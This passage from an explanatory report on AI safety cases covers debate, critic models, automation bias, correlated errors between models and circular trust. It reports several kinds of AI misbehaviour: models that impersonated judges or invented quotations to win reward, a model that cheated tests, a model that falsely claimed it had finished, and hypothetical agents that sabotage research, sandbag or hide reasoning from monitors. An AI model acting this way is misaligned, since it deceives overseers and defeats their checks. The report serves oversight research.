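In two later experiments, AI debaters argued before judges who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both, using scientific sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked about ten little-known technologies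 and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half of their judges started with a false belief about the technology.

| Experiment | Method | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

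Debate beat consultancy by ten points in the COVID-19 experiment, but much of that lead reflects the harm of hearing only from an AI that is wrong half the time. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% of them kept it. Compared with the judges' own first answers, debate gained about seven points, for mainstream and sceptical judges alike.

The 16.3-point gain in the technology experiment is less impressive than it looks. There were two possible answers, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would have gone from 41% accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply roughly 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the 58% for debate isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 49% for consultancy.

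Combining several people's judgements gave a more promising result. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and took a vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving confident judges more weight brought it to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate after reading it made no difference. A safety team could therefore have several reviewers read the same debate separately and then vote, although voting won't help if they all tend to miss the same errors.

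In practice, the AI is usually right much more than half the time, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the AI helping them was right most of the time but not always.

- People alone: 55% right
- People who could question the AI: 71% right
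- The AI alone: 75% right

Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, which matter most for oversight, but their confidence predicted less well whether they were right.

This is a common result. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A safety reviewer can't solve this by deferring to the AI, because part of the reviewer's job is to decide whether to trust AI. Still, if reviewers with a critic's help are less accurate than the critic itself, human involvement is mostly adding noise.

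### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use a weaker model, which they trust more, to judge debates between stronger models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges. Carro and colleagues note that debate did not consistently help these judges when they had the same information as the debaters. A safety reviewer is somewhere between having the debaters' information and lacking it, with access to all the logs but no time to read them.

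In a study by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score (the average of F1 for correct solutions and F1 for incorrect ones) by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and did nothing for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and accepting a wrong solution is the error a safety reviewer most wants to avoid.

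The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just repeating it. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges did much less checking once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a safety team could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less work. This result may not carry over to safety reviews, because a critic of a safety argument can rarely point to anything as decisive as an input that makes a program fail.

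Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study. When the researchers gave the judges no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may be too close in ability to the debater to gain much, while the small models are too weak to evaluate its arguments.

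### A safety case based on debate

Debate can also be a training method. If developers reward models for winning debates, and honest models win more often, training should make models more honest. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that relies on this. Its main evidence comes from how the developer trains the model, so it is an exception to Feakins and colleagues' criticism that AI safety cases start from a finished model.

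The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours in an offline data centre and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims, none of which has been fully established.

| Claim | What the developer would still have to show |
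|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | The agent isn't avoiding strategies that would win |
| An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely | False arguments can't win by being too hard to refute, and the judges have no weaknesses that debaters can exploit |
| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues during use and corrects any drift |
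| A low error rate is safe enough | Serious harm would take many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate |

The first gap is exploration hacking. A model might never try a good counterargument in training so that developers don't reinforce that behaviour. Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to rule this out reliably.

The second row includes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Suppose the debater defending Model M offers a statistical argument with 10,000 steps to show that the time limit made no difference. The opponent may know that one step must be wrong without being able to say which. Debate is useful mainly because a judge can check a flaw that a debater points out more easily than find it alone, and the judge loses that advantage when the opponent can't locate the flaw.

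Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with a newer format in which one debater breaks an answer into sub-claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The format also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a related approach in which the opponent only has to know which sub-claims the outcome depends on most, not which one is false. In M's case, the opponent could ask for a check of the elicitation claim without having found the ten-second limit.

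The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human judges, so developers would have to show both that people judge the narrow questions well and that the model imitates them faithfully. The human judges in the two debate experiments were right 58% and 70% of the time, though they judged broader questions than a judge would face at the end of a good debate.

The fourth claim needs its conditions because a low average error rate doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If bad actions are independent, a run contains ten on average, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth also has a 1% error rate. To prevent this, the sketch relies on continued training during each run, repeated debates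 about the finished paper, and the resets. Even so, it covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm, and Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

The most relevant evidence since then comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

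Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. That matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the other model's solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the other model reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but those critics had not been trained to win.

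A critic trained this way might quote a line that doesn't exist in Model M's log, so the developer should have a chance to reply and the reviewer should check the log. Kenton and colleagues tested only maths problems with known answers, and they expect it to be harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there are no known answers.

### Why reviewers may not benefit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: acting on a system's bad advice and overlooking problems the system didn't flag. The second could easily affect a safety review. If an AI critic lists twelve objections to Model M's case but misses the ten-second limit, the reviewer may be less likely to notice the limit than if there had been no critic.

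The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. People judging safety cases may have the same problem, since checking an objection can take hours.

Training and motivation probably make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of automation bias and finds weak evidence or none when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Much of the stronger evidence came from paid online workers with little reason to care. Safety reviewers are more like the experts, but the survey also notes that harder tasks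 can increase the bias.

Telling reviewers to look things up is not enough either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

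AI's style of argument may make this worse. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts and won 51% of the time. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and originality. A reviewer who assumes a clear, confident objection is well supported will give the AI too much credit.

All the debate experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Academic peer review is closer to a safety review, because reviewers assess long arguments without an answer key. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, in which AI feedback made reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on, though this doesn't show that the comments were correct. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026)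 cites an analysis of over 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which reviews that appeared to involve AI were more lenient towards weak papers.

AI critics also struggle to prioritise. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models take most of their criticisms of a paper from its appendix, while human reviewers treat the appendix and the main text differently. This might be useful in a safety review, where the ten-second limit would probably be in an appendix, but the reviewer would also get many objections to minor details.

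A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each objection can get through 24 in eight hours. If a critic lists 240 objections in random order and only one is serious, the reviewer has a 10% chance of reaching it. The METR investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem when their AI analysts wrote more than they had time to read. A critic for safety cases therefore has to find objections and rank them well.

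### A trial on safety arguments

None of these experiments had people judge a safety argument. The closest evidence comes from the project Viger describes, in which practitioners added about a third of GPT-4's objections to their own safety cases. This shows that they found those objections useful, but it doesn't show that they became better at telling good cases from bad ones.

A proper trial would need cases with a known right verdict, which researchers could make by planting flaws in copies of a sound safety case. They would then randomly assign qualified reviewers to read a case alone, with one AI critique, or with a debate. The trial would have to measure several things:

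- How often reviewers accept flawed cases and how often they reject sound ones. A critic that makes people reject everything would look excellent if researchers counted only the flawed cases.
- Whether reviewers with a critic do better than the critic's own verdict.
- What happens when the critic misses the flaw or invents one.
- How long each review takes, and whether confident reviewers are right more often.

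Some of the critics should also try to mislead the reviewers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes scoring oversight methods by how much they favour truth-telling over deception. By that measure, an honest critic in this trial should change more verdicts than a dishonest one of equal ability.

The main obstacle is the expert time required. Suppose unaided reviewers accept 40% of flawed cases and a critic reduces this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 360 verdicts on flawed cases in each group. At a day per verdict, comparing two groups would take 720 days of expert time, and reviewing sound cases would add more. Short extracts would take much less time, but they would remove the length that makes real safety cases so hard to review.

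## Errors that author, critic and subject share

An AI critic can help a reviewer only with flaws it detects. If the model that drafts a safety case and the model that criticises it tend to miss the same flaws, a lack of objections from the critic is weak evidence that the case is sound.

Suppose Model M's network scans never finish because of the ten-second limit, and M writes in its log that it found no vulnerable machines. The drafting model accepts this and cites it as evidence that M lacks the skill. The critic reads the same line and doesn't object. All three models may have learned from much the same text, and from similar reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) that scored confident reports highly. The reviewer sees the drafting model and the critic agree about M, but all three may be prone to the same mistake.

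This is correlated error, a mistake that two models or two pieces of evidence tend to make together, so that their agreement proves less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. It uses each model's error rate on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

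- Share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of false claims get past both. If ρ is 0.36, about 4.2% do, and the second model catches 58% of the first one's errors instead of 90%. The second model is still worth running, but a reviewer who assumed independence would expect only about a quarter of the actual number of undetected errors.

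### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, the wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are probably just more tempting, and people might choose them too. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. This is a problem for safety reviews, because developers will want to use the most accurate models as critics.

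Taking a vote among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In a safety review, it would be better to check a lone objection than to let the other models outvote it.

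The experiment closest to checking the links in a safety case is about entailment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of texts to nine models from seven families, and used the majority verdict of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

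- Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As more judges of the same kind are added, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so no panel of them could be worth three. The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A reviewer who accepted every link in a safety case that had the unanimous approval of nine models could therefore accept quite a few bad links.

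Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because any mistake that most of them shared became the right answer in the key.

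Different models also make similar errors when they estimate probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Asking three companies' models how likely Model M is to be safe may therefore add little to asking one of them. The members of Barrett and colleagues' panel were probably even less independent, since they were 50 copies of a single model.

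Correlations between pairs of critics can hide how often all of them fail at once. Suppose there are three critics and a safety case has one of four equally likely flaws. All three critics miss the first flaw, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each critic then misses the flaw half the time, and any two both miss it a quarter of the time, as they would if their errors were independent. But all three also miss it a quarter of the time, which is twice the one-eighth that independence would give.

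This seems to happen in practice. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and every model got the same 17 wrong (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would get only 2.3% wrong. Seventeen problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would look the same as shared errors.

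### Choosing a different kind of critic

Using a critic from another company seems to help less than people would expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, against 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with another type of probe it was higher (8.9% against 8.4%). Three of the most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, including Claude and Gemini, were models from different companies.

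The formula shows why the effect is so small. If both models have error rates of 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%. A more accurate critic is therefore often a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

Diversity helps when the critics are about equally good. Chen found that a group of models with less correlated errors beat an equally good group with more correlated errors. The company that made a model is a poor guide to how correlated its errors are with another model's. A safety team could instead plant flaws in old safety cases, see which ones the drafting model misses, and choose the critic that catches the most of those missed flaws.

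Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its exact opposite, such as "the time limit affected M's score" and "the time limit did not affect M's score". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. For the models' written answers, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the test, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check takes little compute, but passing it shows only that the models are consistent.

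### Claude judging Claude

Shared errors also distort the grades that models give one another. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the key. The judge inflated the scores of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This inflation was greater for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Both problems matter if developers use an older, more trusted model to judge a newer one.

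Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or its family's output more favourably. Anthropic tests for this because it often has Claude models review other Claude models' transcripts. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the grader reads transcripts of an AI agent that sometimes does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user, and scores how safely the agent behaved. The transcripts all come from one small Claude model, but the prompt attributes each one either to Claude or to another company's model, so any difference in the average score comes from the label.

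The results below are from that card and from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, and the scale runs from 0 to 10.

| Grader | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A measurable amount, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A noticeable amount in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
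| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, possibly zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None that the test could detect |

These biases are small, and it's reassuring that the newest model in the table shows none. But the test detects only favouritism triggered by a label. A grader could treat every label equally and still overlook the kinds of misbehaviour it would engage in itself.

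One critic objected in June 2026 that the models evaluating Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family. Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts from Opus 4.8's training, and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards helped run the automated audit of Opus 4.8's behaviour, alongside Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It scored about 1,000 transcripts per model on 15 qualities, and Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15.

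Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's judgements may reflect its biases, and that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. Anthropic doesn't think this had a large effect, and cites the self-preference test as evidence. That test can't settle the question, for the reason given above, and Opus 4.7 was the grader that showed a statistically significant bias on it.

The comparison itself provides better evidence. The other models in it were also Claude models, so a general preference for Claude would have helped them too. Opus 4.7 should also resemble itself more than it resembles its successor, yet it didn't give itself higher scores. Shared reasoning therefore doesn't obviously explain Opus 4.8's lead. But a safety argument depends more on whether Opus 4.8 is good enough than on whether it is better than other Claude models. A blind spot shared by all Claude models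 would raise all their scores, and comparing those scores wouldn't reveal it.

Anthropic did most of the testing of Opus 4.8, but outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested it. A direct test for shared blind spots would give Opus 4.7 unlabelled transcripts of misbehaviour that people had already identified, from Claude and from other companies' models, matched for severity. If Opus 4.7 missed more of the misbehaviour by Claude than by the other models, that would be evidence of a shared error.

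### Ten results and one assumption

The problem gets bigger when AI agents do much of the safety research as well as the checking. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what happens if developers hand over more and more of this work, with each generation of models helping to show that the next is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a model is to be safe. A safety case is one form of it. In this paper, the assessment gives the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but catastrophically wrong even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it.

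Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem isn't fuzzy, while saying whether a photo contains a bus is fuzzy but something people do well. Deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave in real use is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Safety research is full of judgements like this because developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, and so can't measure directly whether it would.

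An agent that learns from human approval will also learn the flaws in human judgement. Its individual results may contain errors that reviewers don't notice. For example, an agent might conclude that Model M's test represents real attacks, and reviewers might accept this because they have the same mistaken idea of how attackers work.

In most fields, later research corrects such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity contradicted it. A mistaken assessment of a powerful AI, however, could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

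The assessment can also be wrong even when every individual result is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. For Model M, the shared assumption might be that M can't tell when it is being tested.

Suppose an assessment uses ten results, each with a 20% chance of being misleading, and one sound result is enough to reveal the danger. The assessment then fails only if all ten are misleading.

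- If the results are independent: 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million
- If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and its failure would make all ten misleading: about 0.05, or one in twenty

The second risk is almost 500,000 times the first, although each result is exactly as reliable as before. The shared assumption also wouldn't be easy to spot from the results, because the correlation between any two results' errors would be only about 0.21, lower than the average correlations between models in Kohli's panel.

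Ten more results that rely on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 5%. One result that doesn't rely on it would reduce the risk to 2%, even if that result had a 40% chance of being misleading (0.05 × 0.40). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar point about methods for making AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if independent, but 10% of the time if perfectly correlated. A safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others can therefore be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when they do. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude, from a theoretical analysis of seven methods, that many could fail for the same reasons.

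The 5% in the example is invented, and in practice people may not know what the shared assumption is. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to three sources: agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and concepts. Bayesian networks can represent these connections, but only those that somebody has thought of. If an agent picked out a few key results, the results would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which ones matter.

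### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Human researchers also make mistakes together, so the argument has to show that AI research would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect its errors to be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people overlook.
- Agents make strange mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A reviewer might not think to look for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it.
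- Agents share weights, data and training, so their results are more correlated than those of different people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read, with more connections between the results.
- Safety arguments for very advanced AI may use ideas that people can't follow.

These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often AI research contains errors that reviewers miss. It does cite bad behaviour by current models. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People caught these cases, so they are better evidence that models produce false results than that those results escape detection. Kohli's estimate that people's errors are less correlated than models' supports the third reason, subject to the reservation about the answer key.

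Strange mistakes may also be less of a problem than they seem. A person who only reads an agent's report might not think to look for them, but a person who repeats part of the work is unlikely to make the same ones, though another AI easily could. This is a good reason to have people redo a small sample of the research from scratch rather than spend all their time reading summaries.

Another reply is that safety research does get some real-world feedback. Incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk, and weeks of public use reassured METR about Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is much stronger for a future model that could behave well for months and then cause a disaster the first time it misbehaved.

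Using different methods is probably a better response to correlated error than using different models. In Model M's case, a second AI that reads the same summary may repeat the same mistake about the scans. A simple program that measures how long each command ran would show that none lasted more than ten seconds. Rerunning the test without the time limit would be better still, because the result wouldn't depend on anyone's reading of the old logs. This approach works for flaws in a test, but it is harder to find a different method for questions such as whether M behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

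Researchers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that they get better at the difficult ones, but they couldn't confirm the improvement unless they could judge the agents' work on the difficult tasks. They might instead use debate or another form of scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but existing methods don't include a way to combine judgements about the parts of a task when their uncertainties are correlated. A human judge could assess all ten results in the example correctly and still conclude that the risk was one in ten million by assuming that the results were independent.

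Researchers can test part of this now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that only the researchers know the answers. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. A third proposal is to test whether agents can predict correlated events.

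A version for safety cases could use two sets of ten reports on Model M, with identical scores in both. In one set, all ten tests ran on the same software, and in the other they ran on ten independently written programs. A model that combines evidence well should be less confident about the first set and name the shared software as the reason. If it gave both sets the same probability, developers would know not to rely on it for an overall safety assessment.

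Passing such tests would be encouraging, but solved problems are an unrepresentative sample because they are usually ones that a decisive experiment or proof could settle. An agent could do well on them and still do badly on questions about scheming, where the agent and its reviewers might share a mistake that no experiment has yet exposed.

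## When a model argues for its own safety or its successor's

Models can share honest mistakes about safety, but an unsafe model might also mislead people on purpose. A safety case it writes about itself could look the same as one written by a safe model.

The danger is circular trust, where an argument is credible only if readers already trust the model or one like it. A safety case can be circular in one step and sound in the others. To find the circular steps, a reader can suppose that the author is dishonest and see which steps still support the conclusion. If Model M wrote its own case, the reader could check "M failed all forty tasks" against the scores, but would have only M's word for "M tried its hardest".

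The reader of a safety case may have to trust that its author is honest and competent to judge the evidence, and that nobody has tampered with the evidence. This is harder with some authors than with others.

| Author of M's safety case | Honesty | Competence | Untouched evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M itself | Assumes much of the conclusion | M has to notice its own flaws | M may have worked on the software that tested it |
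| The model before M | Depends on that model's record | It may have to judge a model more capable than itself | M may still have worked on the tests |
| An unrelated model | Depends on that model's record | It may know little about how M works | It sees only what the developer supplies |

A safety case that M writes about itself is circular where it relies on M's honesty. People can test M's competence separately, for example by checking whether it finds flaws planted in other models' safety cases.

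When an older model judges whether M is safe, people have to trust the older model, which may itself have been judged by a still older one. They can start with a model they have studied for a long time, but every later judgement has to be right too. If the models are too alike, this can amount to M judging itself. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic notes that the model's early training used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. If an older model had learned to hide something, its successor could have picked up the same habit, and the older model would be a poor choice to look for it.

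An unrelated model avoids this problem, though it may still make many of the same errors.

### What a convincing case is worth

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that M is safe before reading its safety case, and a safe M would produce a convincing case 95% of the time. How much the reader should learn from a convincing case depends on how often an unsafe M would produce one.

- If an unsafe M would do so equally often: (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.90
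- If checks cut that to 38%: (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.38) ≈ 0.96

In the first calculation, the reader is still 90% sure that M is safe, however good the document is. In the second, the reader becomes 96% sure, but only because an unsafe M would usually have failed the checks. To make the reader 99% sure, the checks would have to stop about 91% of unsafe models.

With checks, the reader also learns something when a model fails to produce a convincing case. Such a failure would reduce the reader's confidence from 90% to about 42% with the checks in the second calculation, but would leave it at 90% if there were no checks.

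A model's convincing case for its own safety can be evidence that it is unsafe. Suppose a safe model admits gaps in the evidence and convinces readers 70% of the time, while an unsafe model hides the gaps and convinces them 95% of the time. A reader who was 90% sure the model was safe should be only about 87% sure after seeing a convincing case. Developers could accidentally create this situation by rewarding models for writing persuasive safety cases.

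The 38% is invented, and a real figure would be hard to get. Developers can estimate it by deliberately making models that misbehave and seeing how many get past the checks. Anthropic describes a related exercise in which an automated audit looked for odd behaviour that researchers had planted in ten versions of an older Claude model, and found it in seven. With only ten versions, the true share that such an audit misses could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If unsafe models produced convincing cases at a rate in that range, the reader in the example would end up between 93% and 99% sure.

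The real rate for a dangerous model could be even higher, because these versions were weaker than current models and were only following instructions to behave oddly. Only one of Anthropic's major exercises included a serious effort to hide the bad behaviour. Human investigators found it, but the model was Claude Haiku 3.5, which is small.

### When it doesn't matter who wrote it

Some evidence is equally good no matter who wrote it. A proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof by the same rules whether or not the author is honest. Other people can rerun an experiment or look up a quotation in the original document.

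M could prove that the test software never stops a command early, and a checker could confirm every step. Somebody would still have to make sure that the proof's formal description of the software matches the software the testers ran.

The Model M argument mixes parts that a sceptic can check with parts that remain a matter of judgement.

| Part of the argument | What a sceptic can check | What remains judgement |
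|---|---|---|
| Result claim | The scores and transcripts, and what happens when someone else runs the test | Very little, if the claim is only that M failed |
| Elicitation claim | The tools, prompts and time limits in the record, and the effect of changing them | Whether an untried method would have drawn out more ability |
| Representativeness claim | Quotations from reports of real attacks | Whether the forty tasks are similar enough to those attacks |
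| Step to the top claim | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises by the stated rule | Whether the rule is right |

A sceptic who found the ten-second limit could rerun the test without it. If M then succeeded, the elicitation claim would be false, regardless of who had made it. If M failed again, the claim would be more credible but still unproven. M might also be failing deliberately, and could do so on every rerun. With a rerun, readers don't have to trust the author's report of the result, but they still have to trust that M was trying to succeed.

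Quotations have a similar weakness, because an author can choose which ones to include. M could quote ten lines from the log accurately and leave out the one about the time limit. The reader can catch this only with the whole log and a way to search it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work directly and judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can study its claims or look into its authors' reputation, and most people do some of both.

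The two kinds of judgement also depend on each other. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could, so the same story would be weaker evidence. Similarly, long and consistent safety cases become less reassuring as the models that write them become more capable.

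### Handing the work to successive models

People can't do or check all the research that advanced AI may require, so some researchers want each generation of models to help align the next and show that it is safe. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers start with agents that can run experiments and design evaluations, after confirming that those agents aren't scheming.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described the matching safety argument in *Safety Cases*. They called it a deference argument, because the developer claims that a system is safe on the grounds that credible AI advisors say so. The argument depends on two conditions:

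- Capability: the advisors' judgement is at least as good as that of the people who would otherwise decide, and they are at least as well informed.
- Trust: the advisors consistently give the best judgement they are capable of.

Clymer and colleagues expected capability to be easy to verify by watching the advisors at work. A developer could, for example, leave a year of safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the main results. Trustworthiness is much harder to verify, because a model that gives good advice in tests might not do so when the developer is relying on it to decide whether to release the model's successor.

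The conditions compare the advisors with people, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve documents they haven't read. A developer could therefore argue that handing over is safer than continuing with human oversight, without showing that it is safe in absolute terms. That claim is easier to defend, but it may not be enough, because if both options carry a 20% risk of disaster, neither is acceptable. People also know much more about how other people fail than about how AI systems fail, which is a good reason to test AI more strictly.

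A developer could support the trust condition in several ways:

- Show that the model isn't faking good behaviour and that its tests were similar to the work it will do.
- Have models monitor one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause harm.
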